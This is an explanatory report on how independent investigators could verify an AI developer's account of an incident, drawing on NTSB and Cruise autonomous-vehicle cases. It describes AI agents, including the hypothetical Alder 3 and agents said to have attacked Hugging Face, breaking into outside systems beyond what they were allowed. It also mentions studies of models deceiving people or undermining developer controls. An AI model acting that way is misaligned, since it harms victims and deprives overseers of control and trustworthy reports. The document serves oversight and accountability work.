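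The investigators came from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency separate from NHTSA. It determines the probable cause of transport accidents and recommends changes, but can't fine anyone or take a vehicle off the road. By law, nobody can use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident, which makes it a little less risky for a company to be frank with the board.

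The NTSB can subpoena records and examine wreckage. It normally makes the company a "party" to the investigation, so the company lends engineers who understand the machine, and it may propose findings. Lawyers can't represent the company in this role, and the board's own staff write the analysis. A party may not publish information from the investigation without the board's approval. In April 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla as a party to a different investigation after Tesla published its own explanation of a fatal crash. By contrast, OpenAI's agreement with METR let OpenAI remove non-public information from the investigators' report.

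In the Tempe case, Uber gave the board sensor data and video from the whole trip, including footage of the operator, and replayed what the system had recorded. Investigators also inspected the car's brakes, lights and tires. They had data from Volvo's factory-fitted recorders too, which was useful because a company other than Uber had designed them.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out what happened in the last seconds:

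| Time before impact | What Uber's system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | Switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding the record of her earlier positions at each switch |
| 1.2 seconds | Predicted a collision, then held back from braking for one second, without alerting the operator |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently |
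| 0.02 seconds | Disengaged as the operator took the steering wheel |

Uber had built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The system would not brake hard just to reduce the impact of a crash it couldn't avoid. Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving.

The car had time to stop. It first detected Herzberg about 110 metres from the point of impact. At the braking rate Tempe police calculated for that road, it could have stopped in about 22 metres once the brakes were fully on.

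The board also examined how Uber ran its tests. Uber could review video of its operators but rarely did. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk management and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. It didn't treat the car's experimental status as an excuse, reasoning that since everyone expected a developmental system to fail sometimes, the danger to the public depended on the precautions around it.

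The NTSB also published much of the underlying evidence, including its *Vehicle Automation Report*, a 16-page factual study of the car's systems. Reporters could read material from the investigation before the board met on 19 November 2019 to decide the cause (KPBS, 2019). METR could publish far less of the evidence behind its report on the Hugging Face attack.

The board's methods also have limits. The investigation took 20 months, and the best evidence about the software came from Uber. Uber told the board that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. This resembles OpenAI's claim that its product's safeguards would have caught the Hugging Face attack. Uber had revised the software after studying this crash, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle a different one.

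The NTSB's recommendations are not binding. In 2019 it urged Uber to finish setting up a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing risks. In July 2026 the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, was still asking Congress to make such systems mandatory in its plans for self-driving vehicles, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

### What Cruise left out

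Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver struck a woman crossing against a red light and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, according to KTVU's *Cruise fined $500,000 for filing false report about driverless car dragging pedestrian* (2024). The car ran over her and stopped. Its sensors didn't detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. She survived with critical injuries.

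The first part of this story made the human driver look responsible, while the second part was Cruise's own failure. In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, describes what NHTSA heard about the dragging:

- On a video call the next morning, Cruise staff summarised the crash without mentioning it. They tried to show a video that included it, but that part didn't play because of technical problems.
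- That afternoon Cruise filed a written report. The form required details of what happened after the crash, and Cruise left out the dragging.
- On the same day Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the full video.
- Ten days after the crash Cruise filed another report and still didn't correct the omission.

NHTSA therefore had the evidence within a day, but in a video that contradicted the written account by showing more than it described. The DMV found out later. According to its suspension order, the video the DMV saw on 3 October ended with the car's first stop, and the DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. It received the full footage on 13 October. Cruise disputed this and said it had shown the DMV everything.

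On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation. It left in place Cruise's permit for testing with a safety driver. Because the permits were separate, the DMV could send Cruise back to an earlier stage without banning it.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and published the firm's report in January 2024. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators. It concluded that staff had relied on the video to inform regulators, although connection problems interfered with it, and that the evidence didn't establish an intention to mislead. But in November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. This doesn't prove that the law firm was wrong, since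 a company may accept such a charge partly to avoid a trial, but it is a reason not to treat the finding of a firm the company hired as conclusive about what the company intended.

The fines were small for a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise paid $500,000 in the criminal case, under an agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms within three years. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that the Public Utilities Commission could have fined Cruise another $1.5 million and that Cruise offered $75,000. They settled on $112,500.

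Losing the permits harmed Cruise far more, because it could no longer carry passengers without a driver in California. Its leaders left, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. General Motors ended the robotaxi programme in December 2024, but it cited cost and competition, so the suspension may not have been decisive.

California may not keep this power in its present form. Duffy has asked Congress for a voluntary pilot programme that could override state laws, so a participating company might be able to operate without the state permits that the DMV used against Cruise. Federal conditions could partly replace those permits. In July 2026 NHTSA exempted the robotaxi company Zoox from some vehicle standards on terms that let the agency set, and later widen, what Zoox may do, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). Zoox still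 needs state permits for now.

### Why an AI agent is harder to check

Suppose one of Cruise's cars and Alder 3, the unreleased model that broke into a haulage company's server, both caused harm on the same night. An investigator with no help from either developer could answer these questions:

| | The car | Alder 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Which model? | The vehicle and its maker are visible, but not the software version | Unknown |
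| Configuration | An empty driver's seat and the sensors are visible, but not the software settings | Unknown |
| Who ran it? | The company that holds the permit | Unknown, unless an address or account gives it away |
| Purpose | The permit and any paying passenger are strong clues | Unknown |
| Real systems in reach | The roads the permit covers | The haulage company's server, and any others whose owners noticed |

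Even for the car, the investigator would need the company's records to explain why it moved with someone underneath. The records that explained the Uber crash also came mainly from Uber. Evidence on the street made those records much harder to fake, because Uber could not have claimed that its car braked in time or that someone else's car hit Herzberg. The haulage company's logs would make records harder to fake only for what Alder 3 did on the haulage company's server.

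Investigators can also keep a damaged car. OpenAI deactivated the research model that attacked Hugging Face, so METR could not run it.

A regulator would have less power over Alder 3's developer than the DMV had over Cruise. California's SB 53 doesn't require a permit to test or sell an AI model, so the state has no permit to suspend. The state's attorney general has to persuade a court to restrict OpenAI's testing, while the DMV could stop Cruise's driverless cars three weeks after the crash, before resolving disputes about the details.

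Cruise could be punished for its omission because NHTSA's form required it to report what happened after the crash. When OpenAI first described the Hugging Face attack, no equivalent form required it to say whether its agents had escaped before, so it could choose what to include. A lawyer could still call OpenAI's statement misleading, but would have to argue about what it implied, because OpenAI had left no required question unanswered.

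The federal order's distinction between test tracks and public roads would carry over fairly well to AI. Companies don't have to report a crash on a private test track, but the order covers the same prototype as soon as it drives on a public road. A sandbox resembles a test track, and a reporting rule for AI could likewise apply whenever an agent gets into a stranger's system, whatever the developer was using it for. A crash is easier to define than a break-in, though, because it requires a physical impact. OpenAI's cases in Australia showed that it can be unclear whether an agent that downloads a file from a badly protected website has broken in.

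Enforcing such a rule would be even harder. NHTSA expects about 5,400 reportable crashes a year involving automated driving systems, and many leave dents, have witnesses or lead to a police report. Tempe's emergency services received a call about Herzberg two minutes after the car hit her. An AI agent's break-in may leave only a few lines in someone's log, and Services Australia had to learn of the Medicare break-in from OpenAI. Some researchers have called for an AI safety board, but it could investigate only the incidents it heard about.

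## What would independent verification require?

An independent check of a developer's account needs complete, unaltered records and an investigator who can choose which ones to read. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argued that, after the attack on Hugging Face, no US agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their article.

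Suppose the developer of Alder 3 says that the break-in at the haulage company happened during "a test of an unreleased model". The developer is claiming both that the run was a test and that the model was unreleased. An investigator with full access could check both claims in six steps.

| Step | What the investigator needs | Who holds it | What a false account would have to forge |
|---|---|---|---|
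| 1. Preserve the records | Copies of the logs, transcripts, settings and weights, stored where the developer can't change them | The developer, its cloud company, any contractor and the victim | Everything in the rows below, before the investigator makes the copies |
| 2. Identify the model version | The log of which weights answered each request, the weights themselves and the date of any release | The developer, and sometimes a cloud company | Server logs, and a set of weights that produces the same text |
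| 3. Recover the instructions and safeguard settings | The system prompt, the task, the scaffolding, the filters' output and a record of how the developer used the scores | The developer or its contractor | A benchmark task, its scores and planning messages from before the run |
| 4. Match the developer's records to the victim's logs | Both sets of records, with accurate times | The developer and the victim | Transcripts with the right commands at the right seconds |
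| 5. Search customer traffic for the same behaviour | Customers' transcripts and account records | The developer, resellers and the customers | Customer transcripts and bills, including copies that customers keep |
| 6. Interview staff | A free choice of whom to interview, and staff's messages to one another | The staff and the developer | The same story from everyone who knows the truth, and messages that fit it |

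### Preserving the run and identifying the model

The investigator has to preserve the records quickly because developers routinely delete data. When Ezell and colleagues wrote their paper in 2025, Anthropic kept customers' conversations for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Services Australia learned of the Medicare break-in after 84 days, so if a customer's agent had carried out the break-in, a developer with a 30-day limit might have had no transcript left. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it when an incident needs investigating.

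The law gives little guidance on what people must preserve when they stop an AI system. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed 40 AI laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found none that fully explained it.

The weights are worth preserving as well as the logs. OpenAI encrypted the weights of the research model that attacked Hugging Face, but an investigator can still use them if somebody has kept the key. Storing an encrypted copy is also much less risky than keeping the model running.

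With the weights, the investigator can test whether Alder 3 wrote the commands. A model chooses each word partly at random, and a number called a seed fixes the sequence of random choices. The same weights, instructions and seed should therefore produce the same text. Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include the exact model version and, where they aren't sensitive, details such as the seed. In practice, tiny differences between computer chips can change one word, which then changes the text that follows.

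Ong, Di Ferrante, Pazdera and colleagues (2025) propose a way around this problem in *TOPLOC*. While a model writes, the company running it saves short summaries of the model's internal calculations. A checker later feeds the finished text through the model that supposedly wrote it and compares the calculations, allowing for small differences. This is faster than generating the text again, because the model can process the whole text at once. In their experiments, the method caught every substituted model and altered prompt. An investigator could use it only if someone had saved the summaries during the run.

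Even when the model is correctly identified, calling it "unreleased" can mislead. If the developer trained Alder 2 for one more day, the result would have different weights that no customer could use. The developer could truthfully call it an unreleased model, although it would behave almost exactly like the one on sale. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose whether an internal model belongs to the same family as a public one. Ezell and colleagues also want a change log for each new version, covering the training data and methods. With both disclosures, the investigator could see how much Alder 3 differed from the product.

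### Purpose, settings and the victim's logs

A filter that was switched on should have produced a verdict on each request. If the investigator finds no verdicts, either the filters were off or someone deleted their output. The scaffolding's settings file should show which, and if an engineer changed that file after the incident, the company's record of code changes would normally show the edit.

The best evidence of purpose comes from before the run. A real test usually has a plan, a request for computing time and a list of tasks. The investigator should also find out how the developer used the scores. If Alder 3's transcripts turn up in the data for the next round of training, the run wasn't only a test, even if the developer called it one in every planning message.

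Matching the records to the victim's logs is the hardest step to fake, because the developer doesn't control the victim's computers. The investigator should check the match in both directions. Suppose the haulage company logged 400 requests from the attacker, and the transcripts account for 388 of them. The other 12 could come from a missing transcript, or from someone else who used the same network address. If the transcripts contain commands that should have reached the company but don't appear in its logs, either the logs are incomplete or the transcripts are wrong.

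The investigator can also compare times. If the developer's clock was three seconds fast, the times in its transcripts and the victim's logs should differ by about three seconds for every matching pair of entries. But a forger who had seen the victim's logs could invent transcripts to fit them, so the haulage company should give its logs to the investigator before the developer sees them. A victim that publishes a detailed timeline first helps the public but weakens this check.

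### Customers and staff

If the first four steps confirm that Alder 3 was being tested, the haulage company might stop there, but the developer's customers would also want to know whether the products on sale do the same thing. Finding out would mean searching customer traffic, where break-ins may be very rare.

Reading a random sample isn't enough. If an investigator read 3,000 customer transcripts and found no break-ins, the true rate would probably be below 1 in 1,000, because at that rate a sample that size would have only a 5% chance of containing none. But if customers do 10 million runs a week, a rate just below 1 in 1,000 would still mean almost 10,000 break-ins a week.

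The investigator therefore must search all the traffic automatically, perhaps for the haulage company's address or for commands like Alder 3's. AI models can look for less obvious cases, but they make mistakes. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the AI analysis of the Hugging Face transcripts "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigator can estimate how many break-ins the search misses by hiding 50 transcripts of known break-ins among the customers'. If the search finds only 40, it probably misses about a fifth of similar cases.

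No method can check all customer traffic. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic offered approved customers agreements under which the developer stores none of their data by default. A developer's report that it found no cases can't cover those customers.

Interviews can reveal things that nobody wrote down, such as whether managers had discussed selling the model, and help investigators learn which records to request. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says employees "help you find your blind spots", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Investigators should choose whom to interview and speak to them separately, since it's harder for five people than for one to keep up a false story. They can also check what people say against old messages between colleagues,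 which staff wrote for each other rather than for an investigator.

### Unaltered records can still be incomplete

Records have integrity if nobody has altered them, and they are complete if none are missing. A developer could hand over 300 genuine transcripts and leave out the one in which Alder 3 attacked a second company, and no test for alteration would detect the omission.

Missing transcripts are harder to detect than altered ones. An investigator can check a transcript for changes by comparing it with another copy, but needs some independent reason to think a transcript existed before concluding that it is missing. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents had written to a shared message board, so METR could look for the author of each message in the transcripts, but an agent working alone would leave no such messages.

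Victims' logs can fill this gap only for attacks that victims notice. The developer's cloud bills can also help. Suppose the developer's list of runs adds up to 9,200 chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour), but the cloud company charged for 10,000. Idle machines and failed runs might explain the other 800, or the list might be incomplete. A hidden run of 40 chip-hours would be only one-twentieth of that difference, so this check is better at finding a large training run than a short run by a single agent.

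### A register of runs

Outsiders could more easily check that a developer's records were complete if the developer listed each run before anyone knew whether it would go wrong. Each entry would give the run number, start time, model weights, instructions, tools, safeguard settings, person responsible and purpose. The developer would send a cryptographic hash of the entry to an outside body, such as a regulator or a university, before the run, and a hash of the transcript afterwards.

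A fingerprint, or hash, is a short number that a fixed formula calculates from a record. Lodging one is called a hash commitment because it commits the developer to the record without revealing its contents. For example, a toy formula might number the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26, multiply each letter's number by its position in the word, add up the results and take the remainder after dividing by 97.

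- TEST gives 20×1 + 5×2 + 19×3 + 20×4 = 167, which leaves a remainder of 70.
- WORK gives 23×1 + 15×2 + 18×3 + 11×4 = 151, which leaves a remainder of 54.

On Monday the developer writes WORK in its private register, because an engineer is about to use Alder 3 for billing code. It sends the regulator only a number computed from that word, 54. On Tuesday Alder 3 breaks into the haulage company, and the developer would prefer the entry to read TEST. But TEST gives 70, which doesn't match the number the regulator already has, so the regulator would notice the change.

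The toy formula is easy to cheat, because TIDE also gives 70. Real systems use formulas such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible fingerprints. A computer that tried a billion billion records a second would need around 10⁵⁹ seconds to find one that matched a given fingerprint, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

The regulator could also cheat. If it knew that every entry was either TEST or WORK, it could calculate both fingerprints and see which one matched. The developer therefore adds a long random number to each entry before calculating the fingerprint, and reveals that number only when it opens the entry.

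Lodging fingerprints would take few resources, even for a large developer. OpenAI told Australian officials that its search for incidents covered "billions" of runs. A developer could combine fingerprints in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until a single fingerprint stood for the whole day. To prove later that one run was among a billion, it would need to show only about 30 other fingerprints, because 2³⁰ is just over a billion. At 32 bytes each, these would take less space than a page of text. Web browsers already rely on public registers built this way to help catch fraudulent website certificates.

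But a hash commitment can't show that the entry was true. If the developer wrote TEST on Monday about an engineer's billing work, the hash would still match the false entry. A match shows only that the developer wrote the entry before Tuesday, and the developer had less reason to lie then than it did afterward.

The developer could also file two entries for the same run, one marked TEST and the other WORK, and open whichever suited it. Numbering prevents this if the outsider accepts only one entry per run and can demand to see any entry. The developer could still leave a run out of the register. That would be risky, because the omission would look suspicious if a victim's logs revealed the run, but a run that nobody noticed would stay hidden.

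Special hardware could give stronger evidence that an entry matches what ran. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth, Marino and colleagues (2025) run benchmarks inside a sealed part of a processor, which signs a statement of the model and code it has loaded. The developer would then find it hard to record "Alder 3" while running Alder 2. But the signature couldn't rule out other runs on ordinary machines.

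California's SB 53 includes no such register. Kwon and Casper point out that New York's RAISE Act will register developers but not their internal systems. They describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to know what to ask for, but can get it only by asking. A regulator that held a developer's run numbers would at least know how many runs it could ask about.

### What METR and other researchers recommend

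In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that independent researchers lead investigations of the most serious AI incidents, or at least review them in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent* describes two sets of questions. One covers what happened: which models took part, under what conditions and safeguards, how their reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or worked together. The other covers causes, including whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

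METR wants investigators to be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read complete transcripts, or get the environments needed to reconstruct the incident
- interview staff
- use AI models to search the training data for similar incidents

For the deepest investigations, it also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the resulting model's behaviour changes.

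METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. But an investigator could determine much sooner whether the incident came from a test of an unreleased model, because that depends mainly on what happened rather than on why the model behaved as it did. METR suggests narrower early investigations to give the public the basic facts. Its access list would cover most of the six steps, but The Decoder's account of the list doesn't mention searching customers' traffic.

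Ezell and colleagues say a developer's incident report should include the exact model version, the tools the agent had, and a version of its activity log without private information. They say the developer should also keep for investigators the timestamped inputs and outputs of every part of the system, records of how the agent accessed each tool, and any error messages. The error messages matter for cases like Anthropic's January incident, in which faulty software prevented the model from giving up.

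Periodic reports on internal models could also help, because developers write them before they know what they will need to explain. Charnock and colleagues argue that disclosures give outsiders a record to check later claims against. They want developers to describe, among other things, the kinds of tasks their internal models do and roughly how many staff can use them. If the developer reported in June that 900 engineers were using Alder 3 to write code, it could hardly claim in July that Alder 3 existed only for testing.

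Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers write a new report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, including an argument for why this is safe. California already requires summaries of the risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule, and New York will do the same from January 2027. A developer could start and stop using a model between two quarterly summaries, so a report required when use begins is better evidence.

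### Who chooses the records?

An investigator may have to accept the records a developer selects, may choose records with the developer's permission, or may have the legal power to demand them.

| Who chooses | Examples | How a developer could still hide something |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly the developer | Apollo Research and Transluce at OpenAI | Keep a model, a period or a document out of the agreed scope |
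| The investigator, with the developer's permission | METR at Anthropic; METR at OpenAI, but only for one training run | Restrict or end the access |
| The investigator, with legal power | The European Commission; the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Conceal or destroy records and risk a penalty |

The OpenAI examples come from a pilot programme that the company announced on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the evaluators will receive some of the resources its researchers use, including saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. The terms differ between the four organisations.

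Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine their developers' controls. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that they may examine only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI can also withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though it has promised not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. But outsiders may struggle to tell whether OpenAI withheld a document to protect a trade secret or because it was unfavourable.

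Apollo's access to staff has similar limits. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview. According to thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that information was missing, but not what the employee had said.

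METR will examine only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, but it can decide for itself what to look for, including behaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed. OpenAI has acknowledged that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR had asked in October for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

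Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's safety tests. According to thezvi, Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. So if OpenAI attributed a future incident to an unreleased model, Transluce might have relevant evidence that it couldn't make public. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but also plans to publish findings.

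None of these assignments is designed to establish where a particular incident came from. thezvi also points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The pilot could still produce useful evidence about incidents, since Apollo will look for attempts by models to undermine controls during internal use, but it wouldn't be enough to settle a dispute over the purpose of one run.

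Critics say the pilot falls short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio quotes Von Arx's complaint that evaluators can't read staff's messages on Slack, the company's chat system. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired after they had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face report said the terms would make it easy for the company to hide things. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason for the firings was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the firings were fair, they may make other staff more careful about what they tell evaluators.

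Anthropic gave much wider access to six METR researchers, who received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues. It can't block the researchers' publications and can ask them to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Of developers' voluntary arrangements, this comes closest to what the six steps require.

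Independence depends on an evaluator's commercial ties as well as its access, because an evaluator that can read everything may still hesitate to publish a finding that could lose it a client. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against significant commercial ties between evaluators and developers.

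Legal powers make verification less dependent on a developer's goodwill. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models. If the documents aren't enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. A provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the developer of Alder 3 could argue that these powers don't apply to a model it has only tested, because the Act exempts testing before release.

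The FTC, which enforces US consumer protection law, has opened an inquiry into the AI industry. It can compel companies to hand over documents and testify, and falsely telling the public that an incident was a test might count as deceptive. But the FTC generally keeps what it collects confidential, so the public might learn little unless it brought a case or published a report.

Illinois will require audits from 2028. Their independence will depend partly on whether the auditors can choose which records they examine. Regular audits are better suited to checking that a developer keeps proper logs than to investigating a particular break-in, since the auditor might arrive months afterwards.

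A subpoena also doesn't guarantee good evidence. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoena largely with public material and redacted messages. An agency needs staff who can tell whether a set of transcripts is complete. Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a federal investigator modelled on the NTSB. It would have the power to compel documents and testimony, which METR lacked, and could bring in experts such as METR.

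### Objections to giving outsiders access

AI companies worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The worry is reasonable, because an investigator who reads training code for weeks will remember some of it. OpenAI's new protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to auditors or regulators under confidentiality agreements and publish only summaries, or publish after a short delay. Arnold and Llerena propose legally protecting certain confidential information, opening an investigation only on clear triggers, and limiting it to the incident.

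These replies are persuasive reasons to withhold the underlying evidence, but less persuasive reasons to withhold the conclusions. The public can learn whether Alder 3 was on sale without seeing its training code. A developer that redacts even that fact should have to explain why.

Access can also create security risks. An attacker could steal an outsider's laptop, and a published description of safeguards could help someone get around them. Delaney and colleagues recommend sending details of protections against malicious insiders to regulators in a confidential annex, because publishing them could help such insiders. In an earlier pilot at OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. This reduced the risk of theft, but the researchers could publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI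 could redact, and they couldn't independently disclose the redactions. Devices can be secured without keeping redactions secret, and the two organisations said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

Customers took no part in the test, so they have a stronger claim to privacy than developers have to secrecy. Searching their traffic could expose medical questions or business plans. Ezell and colleagues recommend giving users anonymous identifiers and sharing private information only where an investigation needs it. The investigator could also write the search, run it on the developer's machines and receive only the number of matches. They could then ask to read the few transcripts that look like break-ins. A customer whose agent attacked someone has a weaker claim to keep that transcript private.

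The cost depends heavily on when the work starts. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its old records for incidents, partly because it had so much data to sort through. With a register, searchers would still need to read transcripts, but they would know which runs had internet access. Charnock and colleagues consider regular reporting manageable. They suggest that developers report benchmark scores for internal models after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first, and note that developers already publish similar scores when they release a model.

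Finally, a careful investigation could delay disclosure. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants evaluators to allow time for fixes before they publish. That is sensible for a flaw that others could exploit, but it doesn't justify a delay in telling the victim. The developer could tell the haulage company at once which passwords Alder 3 had taken, publish provisional answers about the model and the purpose of the run within days, and mark which answers an investigator had yet to check.
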